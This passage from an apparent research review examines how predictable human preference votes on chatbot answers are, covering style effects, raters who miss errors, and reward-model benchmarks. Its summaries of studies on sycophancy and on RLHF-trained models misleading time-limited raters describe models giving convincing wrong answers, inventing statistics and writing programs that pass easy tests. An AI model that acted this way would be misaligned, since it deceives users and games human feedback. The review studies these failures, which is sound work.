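A win rate therefore depends both on how predictable people are and on how much better the best available answer is. If all ten chatbots gave equally good answers, the win rate would be 50% even if the model could predict every real vote. The 54% is low partly because the service picks Gemini's own answer for 61% of prompts, which counts as half a win each time. When it picks another chatbot's answer, that answer wins 59% of the time.

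The gap between 54% and 65% comes from the large differences in taste that the model infers. By its estimates, 46% of people dislike emoji, 42% prefer an answer without a table and 9% prefer shorter answers. It also estimates that 16% of people give no weight to judged accuracy, but this figure depends on the assumption that nobody prefers wrong answers. A version without that assumption fits the test votes equally well and estimates that 10% of people mildly prefer less accurate answers. The judge's errors may also account for some of the apparent indifference to accuracy.

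It is less clear whether these differences are between people or between occasions. Someone who wants a table when comparing phones may not want one when asking about a break-up. The model treats every vote as if it came from a different person, so it can't distinguish one person's changing wishes from lasting differences between people. The simulation assumes that the differences last. If many of them don't, a real service would gain less from learning its users' tastes than in the simulation.

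Under that assumption, a service could learn a user's tastes fairly quickly, reaching a win rate of 60% after 40 simulated choices. Including a user's known tastes in Gemini's prompt gave a higher win rate of 68%, but 42% of the gain over a fresh answer without instructions came from adding or leaving out links. The model scores a link the same whether or not it works.

### Comparisons during a conversation

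Most Arena votes come from people who visit a website to compare chatbots. Scale AI, a company that supplies data to AI developers, instead interrupts ordinary conversations on its own chat service. Users occasionally see two answers, one from the chatbot they have been using and one from a rival, without knowing which is which. They can decline the comparison before seeing either answer.

An answer 2,000 tokens (perhaps 1,500 words) longer than the other answer won 67% of the time and lost 20%. The rest were ties, so the longer answer won roughly 77% of the comparisons that had a winner. Few pairs are likely to differ by that much, since Arena's answers average about 800 tokens, but for those pairs this would be very good prediction from a single feature. The figures also don't adjust for the strength of the chatbots.

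Scale AI adjusted its ranking for length, formatting and loading time. Adjusting for length alone moved Gemini 2.5 Flash from fifth place to tenth. Adjusting for formatting moved OpenAI's o3 from ninth to fifth, because o3 often answered in plain text where other models used headings and lists. Users also tended to prefer answers that took longer to load. The company suggests people may take a delay as a sign of careful thought, but warns that an unmeasured factor could explain the pattern. It reports no overall accuracy for its statistical model. Only 16% of its prompts are coding or reasoning tasks, so its results mainly concern everyday conversation.

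### Votes on whole data analyses

On the comparison site *DSArena*, each answer is a complete data analysis. A user uploads a dataset and a request, and two AI agents write and run code, then produce reports that average 13 pages. These tasks are partly objective and partly open-ended, since a calculation can be wrong but there are many reasonable ways to analyse a dataset.

The researchers measured nine features in 2,038 votes from 779 users. Some features describe the work, such as its running time and the agent's number of tool calls, and others describe the report, such as its numbers of words, tables and figures. The analysis that took longer won 69.3% of the time, the one with more tables 68.7% and the one with more words 68.3%. Each percentage is the accuracy of always picking the analysis with more of that feature, among pairs where the two differ on it.

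Part of that accuracy comes from wide differences in the agents' strengths. Claude Opus 5 won 88.5% of its comparisons and Gemini 3.1 Pro won 14.5%. In a model that included each agent's strength and all nine features, an increase of one standard deviation in the number of figures multiplied the odds of winning by 1.68. The same increase multiplied the odds by 1.59 for running time and 1.58 for the number of tables. The number of words or pages no longer had a detectable effect. Long reports seem to have won because they contained more figures and tables or came from more thorough work, not because of the extra text.

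Users could also tick reasons for their votes, and did so in 1,751 cases. They cited completeness in 61% of these, accuracy in 48% and better charts in 32%. None of the nine features measures accuracy, so the feature model leaves out one of the main reasons users gave.

Three LLM judges compared the reports in 500 of the pairs and agreed with the users 66–67% of the time. In the same pairs, when one report had more figures, users chose it 70% of the time. Counting figures therefore predicted users' choices about as well as asking a capable LLM to judge the reports. But the 500 pairs don't look like a random sample. Users chose the report with more pages in 69% of them, compared with 50% in the full dataset, a difference far too large to be chance. Either these pairs were unusual or the two analyses measured pages differently.

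In 37 pairs, the judges agreed that one report was more correct and the other had better figures. Users chose the more correct report in 40.5% of these pairs, which is statistically indistinguishable from an even split in such a small sample. The judges chose it in 68–78%, but they had an advantage because they also decided which report was more correct.

### Voters, repeated votes and hidden quality

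People who vote on comparison sites have chosen to visit them and may know more about chatbots than most users do. On Scale AI's service, 89% of users have a college education. Some votes don't reflect a judgment of quality, and analyses that keep arbitrary votes will underestimate how predictable people are. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, LMArena (Arena's name in 2025) removes votes from people with statistically abnormal voting patterns and from conversations that try to make a chatbot reveal its name. It also discards about 10% of votes because their prompts repeat very common ones.

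Each pair of answers gets only one vote, except in Arena's comparisons of AI-generated videos, where several people can vote on the same pair. With one vote per pair, the highest accuracy a predictor could reach is unknown. Compar:IA's public data have no user identifiers. Arena links some votes by the same visitor, so researchers can build rankings for individuals, but most of these linked votes come from a single sitting.

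Style and quality also tend to occur together, and votes alone can't separate them. In an example from LMSYS, an answer that works through the steps of a reasoning problem is both longer and more likely to be right, so removing the effect of length would also remove some of the effect of quality. Zilinskas and colleagues tested whether style control makes rankings agree better with benchmarks of ability. Among 38 chatbots, the correlation with one broad index was 0.72 for the raw ranking, 0.70 after adjusting for formatting and 0.64 after adjusting for all thirteen features. The adjustment may therefore have removed useful information along with bias, although voters may also want things that benchmarks don't test.

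The effect of style on votes may vary with the task. LMArena found that style affected votes differently for answers based on web searches than for ordinary chat, and in August 2025 it went back to the plain Bradley–Terry model as the default for its search leaderboard. Fradkin and colleagues' accuracy score accounts for one reason a long answer may be better, but a long answer can also be more complete or better explained. To find out how much presentation itself matters, researchers have to change it while keeping the content the same.

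## Experiments on whether raters notice errors or respond to presentation

An accuracy feature can help predict people's choices only if people notice the errors it counts. Regressions give mixed evidence on whether they do. Li and colleagues found that severe errors reduced an answer's votes, while Calderon and colleagues found no shared weight on factuality, and both relied on a language model to judge accuracy. Experiments are more informative because researchers can change an answer's tone or accuracy and compare people's judgments with a known standard.

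### Confident answers and missed errors

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had five language models summarise news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions. For some answers, the model had a hidden instruction to sound authoritative, sound cautious, use technical language or write as if for a child; others had no such instruction. One group of crowdworkers marked the errors in each answer, and another rated its overall quality from 1 to 5. The researchers then checked 300 of the 1,500 answers themselves to estimate the true error rates.

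The table shows how many answers, excluding refusals, each group marked as containing a factual error. The last column divides the crowd's figure by the researchers', which gives the largest share of errors the crowd could have caught if every error it marked was real.

| Instruction | Crowdworkers | Researchers | Most the crowd could have caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |
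| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| Technical language | 4.4% | 18.6% | 24% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% | 20% |

Crowdworkers marked the fewest errors in the authoritative answers, where the researchers found about twice as many as in the cautious ones. The researchers' percentages are based on only about 50 to 60 answers per row, so the true error rates may not differ that much. But in every row except the cautious one, the gap between the crowdworkers and the researchers is too large to be chance. The crowdworkers missed these errors even though they were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google.

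The instructions changed more than tone. Cautious answers tended to be shorter and to make fewer claims that could be wrong, and the share of refusals rose from 3.5% to 24%. Comparing two groups' verdicts on the same kind of answer reduces the effect of these differences, but doesn't isolate tone as the cause.

Even the errors that crowdworkers noticed had a limited effect on overall quality scores. In an earlier part of the study, with 900 answers, Hosking and colleagues used a regression to estimate how much each of ten types of error affected these scores. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most. Factual errors and misrepresentations of the request lowered it much less. Harmful content, poor grammar and some other errors had no weight in the regression, probably because they were very rare.

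A bad impression can also make people report errors that aren't there. The researchers sometimes showed crowdworkers an answer that a model had written for a different prompt. The crowdworkers rightly marked it as irrelevant, but they also marked it as less factual, although the instructions asked them to judge facts regardless of the prompt. A human rating of accuracy may therefore partly measure how much the rater liked the answer.

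### True answers against convincing false ones

Sharma and colleagues tested whether people prefer truthful answers. They collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. For each prompt, one answer explained why the user was wrong, and the other argued persuasively that the user was right. Five crowdworkers per prompt chose between the two answers and were told not to look anything up.

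The crowdworkers tended to prefer the true answer, but did so less reliably for harder misconceptions. The researchers measured difficulty by the probability Claude 2 assigned to the misconception being true. One of the hardest misconceptions is that the product of two irrational numbers is always irrational. A crowdworker who doesn't think of a counterexample, such as √2 × √2 = 2, has to choose between two confident explanations.

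The test favoured the false answers because Sharma and colleagues generated 4,096 versions of each and used a reward model to pick the best, but didn't select the true answers this way. They also acknowledge that some of the "misconceptions" may be true. Disputable claims, such as that vegan diets can prevent chronic disease, would tend to end up in the harder groups, so choosing the "false" answer in those groups isn't always a mistake.

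The crowdworkers judged a reply to someone else's belief, which probably made it easier to be impartial. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes later experiments in which people used agreeable chatbots themselves and rated the sycophantic answers higher in quality.

### Reading and programming under time limits

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how often people accept wrong answers when time is short. In the reading task, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question was right. They could consult a passage of about 5,000 tokens and read a model's argument for one of the answers. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on tests they wrote.

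The researchers compared models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward-based training that Bai and colleagues used. They used two reward models for reading. For programming, they rewarded the model if its program passed the two easiest tests.

| Task and source of reward | Wrong verdicts, before and after training | Wrong answers accepted, before and after training |
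|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model for this task | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, reward model from Arena votes | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Guessing on the reading task would be wrong half the time, so readers did only slightly better than chance even before the training. The training made answers more convincing but barely more accurate. Less effort doesn't explain the extra mistakes, since readers used their full three minutes both times and programmers spent slightly longer on the programs written after the training.

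Participants' comments suggest why they accepted wrong answers. One reader was persuaded by statistics that the model had invented. Wrong programs from the trained model often passed all the tests that the students wrote. These programs were also harder to read, so the students relied on their tests even more.

Students wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. Their verdicts correlated more strongly with whether a program passed the two easiest tests in the benchmark (0.59) than with whether it was actually correct (0.49), because passing the easy tests was closer to what the students checked. Two students' verdicts had a correlation of 0.63 with each other.

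The increase after training may not occur in ordinary RLHF. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the code cut the reading passages to 482 tokens during training, so the model usually lacked the information needed to answer correctly. The reward models received none of the passage. When Chandna and colleagues corrected these problems and used a newer model in one of the three set-ups, accuracy rose with training. Wen and colleagues reply that such cuts are common in practice and that withholding the passage simulates people who have no time to read it.

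Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human part of the experiment. Their criticism weakens the claim that normal training teaches models to mislead people, but people in the original experiment still accepted many wrong answers, including 41–47% of the wrong answers on the reading task before RLHF. They were judging correctness and earned more when they judged correctly. Visitors to a comparison site have no such incentive and may check less.

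### Lists, bold text and emoji

Raters can judge an answer's formatting without checking whether its content is correct. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, compared the preferred and rejected answers in 49,865 pairs from Chatbot Arena. Preferred answers averaged 192 words and rejected ones 160. The last column of the table shows the best possible accuracy for a predictor that knows only which answers contain a feature, calculated with the formula used earlier for refusals, ½ + ½|p₁ − p₂|.

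| Feature | Preferred answers with it | Rejected answers with it | Best accuracy from this feature alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| List | 38.84% | 31.67% | 53.6% |
| Bold text | 7.61% | 4.54% | 51.5% |
| Exclamation mark | 18.52% | 15.77% | 51.4% |
| Emoji | 0.73% | 0.62% | 50.1% |

Bold text predicts little here, partly because few answers contained any. Zilinskas and colleagues found a stronger association on the French comparison site. When formatting was the only style information in their model, answers with one standard deviation more bold text had 19% higher odds of winning, compared with 6.6% for lists.

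Both sets of results are observational. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues also ran a controlled test in which they removed one kind of formatting from an answer and changed nothing else, but only models judged these pairs. GPT-4 Turbo favoured the version with bold text 89.5% of the time and the version with emoji 86.75% of the time, counting ties as half a win. People may react much less strongly, since Arena voters showed almost no preference for emoji.

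Other experiments changed how texts were presented to human readers. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), people compared scientific texts with versions that an LLM had rewritten. They tended to prefer the rewritten versions, especially for clarity and excitement, though they preferred the original in a substantial share of cases. A rewrite can improve the explanation as well as its style, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of style. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) tested a smaller change, the stated source of an argument, and found that it affected how logically accurate people thought the argument was.

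### Experts, tools and closer checking

If people miss errors because checking is hard, then knowledge, time and tools should help. Recent studies give some support to this, but they mostly measure whether people find errors, not whether their preferences change.

Knowing the subject seems to help raters notice errors. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) fact-checked 50 conversations and found at least one error in nine of the twelve answers that made factual claims. Most of the errors were plausible, such as slightly wrong numbers or invented books by real authors. In two cases the user picked the option with the most mistakes. But one user, an expert on Italian comics, kept testing the chatbot until it made something up.

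Recruiting people who call themselves experts may not improve accuracy. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) asked people whether "they" in a text referred to one person or several. Crowdworkers who said they had expertise in English were right 68.5% of the time, compared with 69.0% for other crowdworkers and 80.8% for local students of English. The researchers suspect that the recruitment site didn't make clear that "expertise" meant linguistics.

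Tools can reveal errors that people overlook. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) used an LLM to suggest possible errors in summaries, which the researchers then checked. They found inconsistencies in 128 of 500 summaries that had been labelled consistent with their source in an earlier dataset. Sometimes they couldn't decide whether a suggested error was real, even with the source in front of them. The study combined LLM suggestions with expert checking, so it can't show how much each contributed to finding the errors.

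Even people who are looking for errors may not find the same ones. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), pairs of people marked errors in the same texts, and their markings overlapped by at most 0.34, where 1 would be complete agreement. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) also found that evaluators recognised fewer errors as answers became more plausible and fluent.

One approach is to ask people to look for errors before they give an overall rating. Hosking and colleagues found that nearly every type of error correlated more strongly with overall scores from people who had just checked for errors than with scores from people who hadn't. Checking may have led people to give errors more weight. But the people who checked also supplied the error ratings, so a general liking or dislike of an answer could have affected both their error ratings and their overall scores.

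Careless reading may also explain some apparent differences in taste on open-ended tasks. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) describes conversations in which some crowdworkers thought a reply dismissed the other person's feelings and others thought it validated them. No two experts disagreed in this way about those conversations.

### When correctness predicts choices

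These experiments suggest that correctness predicts people's choices when they can check it, and that signs of competence, such as confidence and detail, are better predictors when they can't. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* similarly argues that reward models underweight factual correctness largely because annotators have limited knowledge and resources.

A simple model shows how this affects prediction. Suppose exactly one of two answers is right. A rater notices the error with probability d and then picks the right answer. If the rater doesn't notice, they pick the answer that looks more competent with probability q. If the wrong answer looks more competent in half of all pairs, then

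accuracy of always predicting the right answer = (1 + d) / 2

accuracy of always predicting the more competent-looking answer = d/2 + (1 − d)q

A feature model with both features can do as well as the better of these two rules. The table shows the results when q is 70%.

| Errors noticed | Predicting from correctness | Predicting from appearance | Using both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 95% | 52% | 95% |
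| 50% | 75% | 60% | 75% |
| 30% | 65% | 64% | 65% |
| 10% | 55% | 68% | 68% |
| 0% | 50% | 70% | 70% |

The "correctness" column also shows the share of raters who choose the right answer. When raters notice no errors, their choices can be predicted 70% of the time but are right only half the time. When they notice 30% of errors, they choose the right answer more often, but their choices are harder to predict because correctness and appearance can favor different answers. When they notice less than about 29% of errors, knowing which answer is right does not improve a prediction based on appearance.

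Detailed answers may be right more often, in which case a rater who relies on detail will do better than this simple model predicts. The 70% figure is only an illustration, and the share of errors that people notice will vary with the people, the task and the chatbots. Hosking and colleagues and Sharma and colleagues used answers from language models available in 2023. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones may be harder to spot.

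A task can therefore have an objectively correct answer without producing predictable or accurate preferences. Anyone with a calculator can check the answer to 17 × 24, but an answer about a long passage is hard to check in three minutes, even though the passage contains the information needed. To predict people's choices on such questions, researchers need to know which errors raters are likely to notice as well as which answer is right.

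## Reward models tested on tasks with and without a correct answer

A reward model takes the full text of both answers as input, so its accuracy can show how much a feature model is missing. If both models do badly on some type of task, they may already be close to the highest accuracy possible, or the reward model may be missing the same things as the feature model.

### Correct answers and preferred answers

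Reward models often score higher on objective benchmarks than on open-ended ones, but the scores may measure different things. The preferred answer in an open-ended benchmark is usually the one somebody chose, while in an objective benchmark it is usually the correct one, whether or not people would choose it.

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces two tests, one based on human votes and the other on questions with correct answers. The first uses 16,038 Arena votes from 6,120 people and ignores ties when scoring. For the second, chatbots answered questions from five benchmarks 32 times each, and the researchers paired correct answers with incorrect ones from the same chatbot. They assumed that experts would always prefer the correct answer, but nobody was asked to choose between the paired answers.

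Reward models often failed to pick the correct answer even on tasks that had one. The reward model with the best average chose correctly in 79% of pairs on competition mathematics, 68% on short programs and 59% on graduate-level science questions. Always choosing the longer program was right only 31% of the time, so always choosing the shorter one would have done about as well as that reward model did on programs.

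Newer reward models do much better on both tests. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a series of reward models on 26 million preference pairs and compared them with earlier ones.

| Reward model | Human votes | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 (earlier series) | 62.2% | 62.5% |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B (earlier, larger) | 64.2% | 64.4% |
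| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 70.6% | 75.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 77.3% | 83.4% |
| The same, with extra training pairs | 79.8% | 87.2% |

The two earlier models predicted votes about as well as they identified correct answers. As the models improved, their accuracy on votes fell behind their accuracy on correctness, by seven points for the best model. We would expect this gap if the highest possible accuracy is lower for predicting single votes than for identifying correct answers, where it is close to 100% when the benchmark's answers are right. The gap doesn't show that votes on open-ended tasks are harder to predict than votes on objective ones, because the Arena votes cover both.

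### Votes on mathematics, code and everyday requests

A fairer comparison uses human votes for every type of task. *DualEval* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested two reward models on Arena votes that had a winner. One is Arena's own model, which has 32 billion parameters and was trained on more than five million preference pairs. The other is the public Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B. The table adds 95% margins of error, calculated from the number of votes as 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

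| Type of prompt | Votes | Arena's model | Public model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 120 | 87.5% ± 5.9 | 70.8% ± 8.1 |
| Coding | 195 | 73.9% ± 6.2 | 57.3% ± 6.9 |
| Other specialist knowledge | 200 | 71.5% ± 6.3 | 65.5% ± 6.6 |
| Everyday requests | 376 | 74.2% ± 4.4 | 59.6% ± 5.0 |

Arena's model scores 13.3 points higher on mathematics than on everyday requests (standard error 3.8), a gap very unlikely to be due to chance. For the public model, the gap is 11.2 points (standard error 4.9). The public model also scores higher on mathematics than on specialist knowledge, but that difference is small enough to be due to chance.

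Arena's model predicts votes on code 0.3 points less accurately than votes on everyday requests, even though tests can show whether a program works. The margin of error on that difference is nearly eight points either way, so a modest gap in either direction is possible, but a lead for code as large as the one for mathematics is not.

One possible reason is that visitors can compare the final answers to a sum more easily than they can test two programs. The public model picks the correct program in 73.8% of the coding pairs on JudgeBench, a benchmark of checked answers, but it predicts only 57.3% of these coding votes. The two sets of pairs differ, so the gap is only weak evidence that visitors' preferences in code differ from correctness. That difference would fit the regressions on Arena votes, in which severe errors weren't among the strongest predictors for code.

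The higher accuracy on mathematics could also come entirely from the share of pairs with exactly one right answer. Suppose Arena's model predicts 95% of choices in those pairs and 74% in the rest, where 74% is its accuracy on everyday requests. It would then score 87.5% on mathematics if about 64% of the pairs had exactly one right answer. Li, Huang and colleagues don't report how many pairs did, so it's unclear from their results whether the higher accuracy comes from this share or from a difference in how people judge mathematics.

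The researchers took the everyday requests from a general collection of Arena votes and the other three types from a collection of expert-level prompts. An LLM then sorted the prompts, and the researchers kept those it sorted with the most confidence. The difference in source makes mathematics and coding harder to compare with everyday requests, but not with each other, since both came from the expert-level collection.

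### The supposed 70% limit on subjective requests

Jia and colleagues argue that reward models can't exceed about 70% on subjective tasks. They tested seven models on two sets of Arena votes on creative and everyday requests, with 980 and 793 pairs. They call the results DailyBench results, although DailyBench is a set of 522 prompts for ranking chatbots. The models' averages ranged from 60.0% to 68.7%, while their scores on RewardBench 2 ranged from 59.0% to 84.1%.

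Scores on subjective requests span a narrower range partly because chance is 50% on this benchmark and about 25% on RewardBench 2. On both benchmarks, the best model beats chance by nearly twice as much as the worst model does.

Jia and colleagues support the 70% limit by pointing out that human raters agree with each other only 70–80% of the time. But a model's accuracy can exceed the rate at which raters agree, and agreement of 70–80% allows an accuracy of up to 82–89%. The agreement figures also come from other datasets, so they may not apply to these votes.

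Scores on other Arena votes also suggest that the limit comes from the models they tested. Arena's own model predicted 74.2% of votes on everyday requests, although the margin of error extends down to about 70%. The best of the seven models, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 77.3% on Frick and colleagues' votes. About 16% of those votes were on mathematical prompts, so even if the model predicted all the mathematical ones correctly, it must have scored about 73% on the rest. The rest include coding and factual questions, so this isn't a direct test on subjective requests.

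The choice of votes affects the score about as much as the choice of model. The public model in *DualEval* scored 59.6% on that paper's everyday requests, 66.9% on Jia and colleagues' pairs and 70.6% on Frick and colleagues' votes. Since the same model's scores can differ by 11 points across samples from one website, a figure like 70% is unlikely to apply to subjective preferences in general.

Jia and colleagues also conclude that people have no unified preferences on subjective requests. They had GPT-4o suggest reasons for preferring each answer, then sorted all the reasons into two groups by meaning. The groups didn't match the division between winning and losing answers. But this method splits the reasons by their biggest difference in meaning, which might just be topic, such as stories versus travel. And if voters shared no preferences, a model given no information about the voter couldn't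 score 68.7%.

Their own models did far better, at around 97%, when given a list of criteria with the two answers. GPT-4o had written the criteria as reasons to prefer one particular answer in that pair, so the models only had to work out which answer the criteria described, rather than predict human choices in the usual sense.

### Creative writing with the errors removed

The lowest scores come from a benchmark meant to test only taste. For *Beyond Correctness*, Ying, Li and colleagues (2026) had 20 language models respond to prompts in eight genres, including fiction, poetry, role-play and advertising. One prompt was for a poem about a grandmother's old refrigerator, which no longer cools and is now used as a cupboard. They automatically screened out about 15% of the responses for bad grammar, factual inconsistencies or clear violations of the prompt.

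Trained annotators then scored the responses from 0 to 3, where 2 means competent but predictable and 3 means creative. The researchers kept a pair only if at least two of three annotators favoured the same response, the scores differed by at least one point, and the responses were similar in length. The resulting benchmark, WritingPreferenceBench, has 1,200 English pairs and 600 Chinese pairs.

| Type of model | Average accuracy | Best result |
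|---|---|---|
| Four standard reward models | 52.7% | 62.6% (RM-Mistral-7B, English) |
| Fourteen LLM judges | 53.9% | 68.7% (Doubao-1.5-Pro, English) |
| Three reward models that reason in writing first | About 65% | 81.8% (RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, English) |

The study's headline result compares the averages for the first two groups with 81.8% for models that reason first, but 81.8% is one model's score in English. That model scored 73.3% in Chinese, and the other two reasoning models scored between 50.3% and 62.6%. The best standard reward model did about as well in English as the larger of those two models.

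Averages near 50% also hide real differences, since a score of 62.6% on 1,200 pairs is far above chance. Two of the standard models have the same English average, 46.8%, and identical scores in seven of the eight genres. This looks like a copying error, but leaving one of them out would raise the group's average by less than a point.

Even so, the 81.8% is strong evidence that these preferences can be predicted. A model has already reached that accuracy on the English pairs, with a margin of error of about two points, so the ceiling on accuracy for those pairs must be around 80% or higher. The four standard reward models scored close to chance on creative writing because of their own limitations, not because people's choices were close to random.

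The filtering helps explain why so much was predictable. The requirement that at least two of the three annotators agree excludes little, because with two responses to choose from, two annotators must agree unless someone rates the responses equally. The minimum gap in scores has a larger effect. In English, the preferred responses averaged 2.9 and the rejected ones 1.6, roughly the difference between a publishable piece and a competent or formulaic one. Removing the close calls raises the highest accuracy a model can reach, so the benchmark can show that people share some creative preferences, but not how predictable their choices would be on an ordinary pair of stories.

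The matching for length is also doubtful. The preferred English responses average 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840, although *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), which reuses 263 of the pairs, describes them as controlled for length. A few very long responses account for much of the gap, since the medians are about 962 and 792. Ying and colleagues don't report how often the longer response was preferred, so length may have contributed to the 81.8%.

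They put a lot of emphasis on the differences between genres, where one model's accuracy ranges from 18.2% to 61.5%. The 18.2% is for Chinese poetry, which seems to have only 11 pairs, since nearly all its scores are multiples of one eleventh. A model that guessed would get two or fewer of 11 right about 3% of the time. The reward models have 112 genre scores between them, so chance alone would probably produce some results this extreme.

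Thirteen of the fourteen LLM judges scored below 50% on English scripts, and three scored 17.4%, apparently 4 out of 23. That is too low to be explained by guessing. The judges seem to have favoured the scripts that the annotators disliked, although 23 pairs are too few to conclude much about scripts in general.

In English, the best model scored higher on fiction (89.6%) and poetry (92.0%) than on functional documents such as CVs and product manuals (79.3%). It scored lowest on role-play, at 65.5%.

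### Predicting upvotes on stories

A larger dataset of human-written stories shows a similar result without relying on one unusual model. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) pairs stories that Reddit users wrote for the same prompt. In each pair, the winner had clearly more upvotes despite being posted later. The longer story won 65% of the time, and the researchers then removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often.

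After training on 43,827 pairs of stories, the best reward model predicted the winner in 78% of 2,480 new pairs. The best LLM judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 73% without any training on the stories. Length can't explain either result, and neither can a chatbot's recognisable style, since people wrote the stories. Fein and colleagues read 50 pairs and found that winning stories often had a surprising twist or joke and losing stories were often dry or confusing.

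The 78% is higher than Arena's model scored on code or everyday requests, but this doesn't make stories more predictable than code. An upvote count combines the reactions of many readers and is less noisy than one visitor's vote. Fein and colleagues also dropped pairs with similar counts. Their result does show that a task with no correct answer can have highly predictable group preferences. (Whether written criteria can capture what such models learn is a separate matter, which Spangher and colleagues tested across 42 creative tasks.)

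Reasoning before the verdict lowered the accuracy of Fein and colleagues' trained reward model to 72%, whereas the best model on WritingPreferenceBench reasons first. The difference may come from how the models learned to reason. Fein and colleagues trained theirs to imitate explanations written by GPT-4.1. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), imitating explanations improved accuracy on creative writing less than reinforcement learning did, and the trained judges that reasoned first were more accurate than those that didn't. The labels in that study came from a model trained on Reddit votes, so the judges may partly have learned that model's tendencies.

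Whether preferences are harder to predict on writing or on reasoning can depend on the type of reward model. On *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of varied preferences, a standard reward model scored 67.7% on writing and 65.9% on reasoning, while one that writes out its verdict scored 62.4% and 65.7%. A claim that preferences are harder to predict on one type of task therefore needs support from more than one type of model.

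### Agreement on objective and subjective pairs

Labels may be less consistent on subjective tasks. To check the labels for their training data, Liu and colleagues relabelled a set of carefully verified pairs in four ways and measured how often each method matched the original label.

| Labelling method | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| LLMs alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without LLM tools | 81% | 76% |
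| LLMs with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with similar labelled pairs as examples | 93% | 84% |

Every method did worse on the subjective pairs. The gap was 12 points for LLMs alone and five for people without LLM tools. On objective pairs, people without these tools were less reliable than the assisted methods, probably because checking a fact or a program is hard without help.

These figures are weak evidence about ordinary taste. The original annotators could use search engines and LLMs, followed written guidelines for each pair, and discarded pairs they couldn't decide on. A second labeller could therefore agree by applying the same guidelines, regardless of which answer they liked more. The researchers also describe the objective pairs as having non-controversial labels and the subjective ones as potentially controversial, so some of the gap follows from how they divided the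 pairs.

A competition with separate judgments of each quality seems to show a much larger gap. In *Overview of the Preference Prediction Task at the ELOQUENT 2025 lab* (Mikhailov, Artemova and colleagues, 2025), annotators compared 1,242 pairs of answers on five criteria. The winning team's system predicted 94% of the safety judgments and 75% of the truthfulness judgments, but only 46% for relevance, 39% for overall quality and 30% for naturalness.

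Annotators chose between "A is better", "B is better", "both are good" and "both are bad", so random guessing scores 25%. But for most harmless requests, both answers are probably safe, so a system that always chose "both are good" could score very well on safety. Mikhailov and colleagues don't report how often annotators chose each option. The organisers' simple baseline scored 18% on safety and 50% on overall quality, where it had the highest score of any system. This could happen if the baseline rarely predicted ties and ties were common only for safety. The results therefore can't show that people's judgments of truth and safety are more predictable than their tastes.

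### Recognising the author

A reward model can be accurate without reading the answers closely. *Style over Substance* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) examined a dataset in which people watched a video and chose the more accurate of two AI-written descriptions of the emotions in it. The paper compared judges of about seven billion parameters each, trained on the task, to a logistic regression given only the length of each description and which AI system wrote it.

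On 1,625 pairs, the regression had a weighted F1 score (close to accuracy here) of 65.8, compared with 66.5 for a judge that read the descriptions and 66.8 for one that also received the video and sound. The systems' identities alone gave 65.5, and length alone gave 56.1. The judges didn't receive the systems' names, but a simple classifier could identify the system from its wording 99.5% of the time. The systems' win rates ranged from 32% to 79%, so recognising the system was very useful for predicting preferences.

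People weren't necessarily choosing by style, since a system may win often because it describes emotions more accurately. Its identity would then be an indicator of quality. Yang and colleagues also tested the judges on the 552 pairs where people preferred the description from the system that usually loses. The trained judges mostly scored between 20 and 42, well below what guessing would score. But selecting only these pairs also selects for any careless or idiosyncratic choices, so even a very good judge would do worse on them.

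In *DualEval*, Li, Huang and colleagues ranked 18 chatbots using the verdicts of Arena's reward model, then used the ranking to predict the reward model's verdicts on new questions. The predictions, which used no information about the particular answers, matched 81% of the verdicts on coding and on specialist knowledge, and 73% on mathematics. These figures exclude pairs of answers with nearly equal scores and pairs where both scored badly.

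The ranking predicted a reward model's verdicts, not people's votes. Those verdicts mostly followed the chatbots' general strength in coding, but depended more on the particular answers in mathematics. A reward model's lead over a model based on a list of features may therefore shrink once the feature-based model also takes into account which chatbots wrote the answers, and it may shrink less in mathematics than in coding.

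## How much of the unpredictability is disagreement between people

Even the best reward models fail to predict about a fifth of Arena votes. Some of these misses are unavoidable, because two people can read the same pair of answers and choose differently.

A person may make an unexpected choice because they are inconsistent, because their tastes consistently differ from other people's, or because of their situation, as when a reader who usually enjoys long stories is in a hurry. Information about the person would help predict the effect of taste, and information about the situation would help predict its effect, but nothing can predict inconsistency. A single vote doesn't show which of the three caused the choice.

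### Data that can separate the causes

Let a be the rate at which two people agree on a pair, and s the rate at which one person makes the same choice when asked again. The rate of disagreement then splits into two parts:

1 − a = (1 − s) + (s − a)

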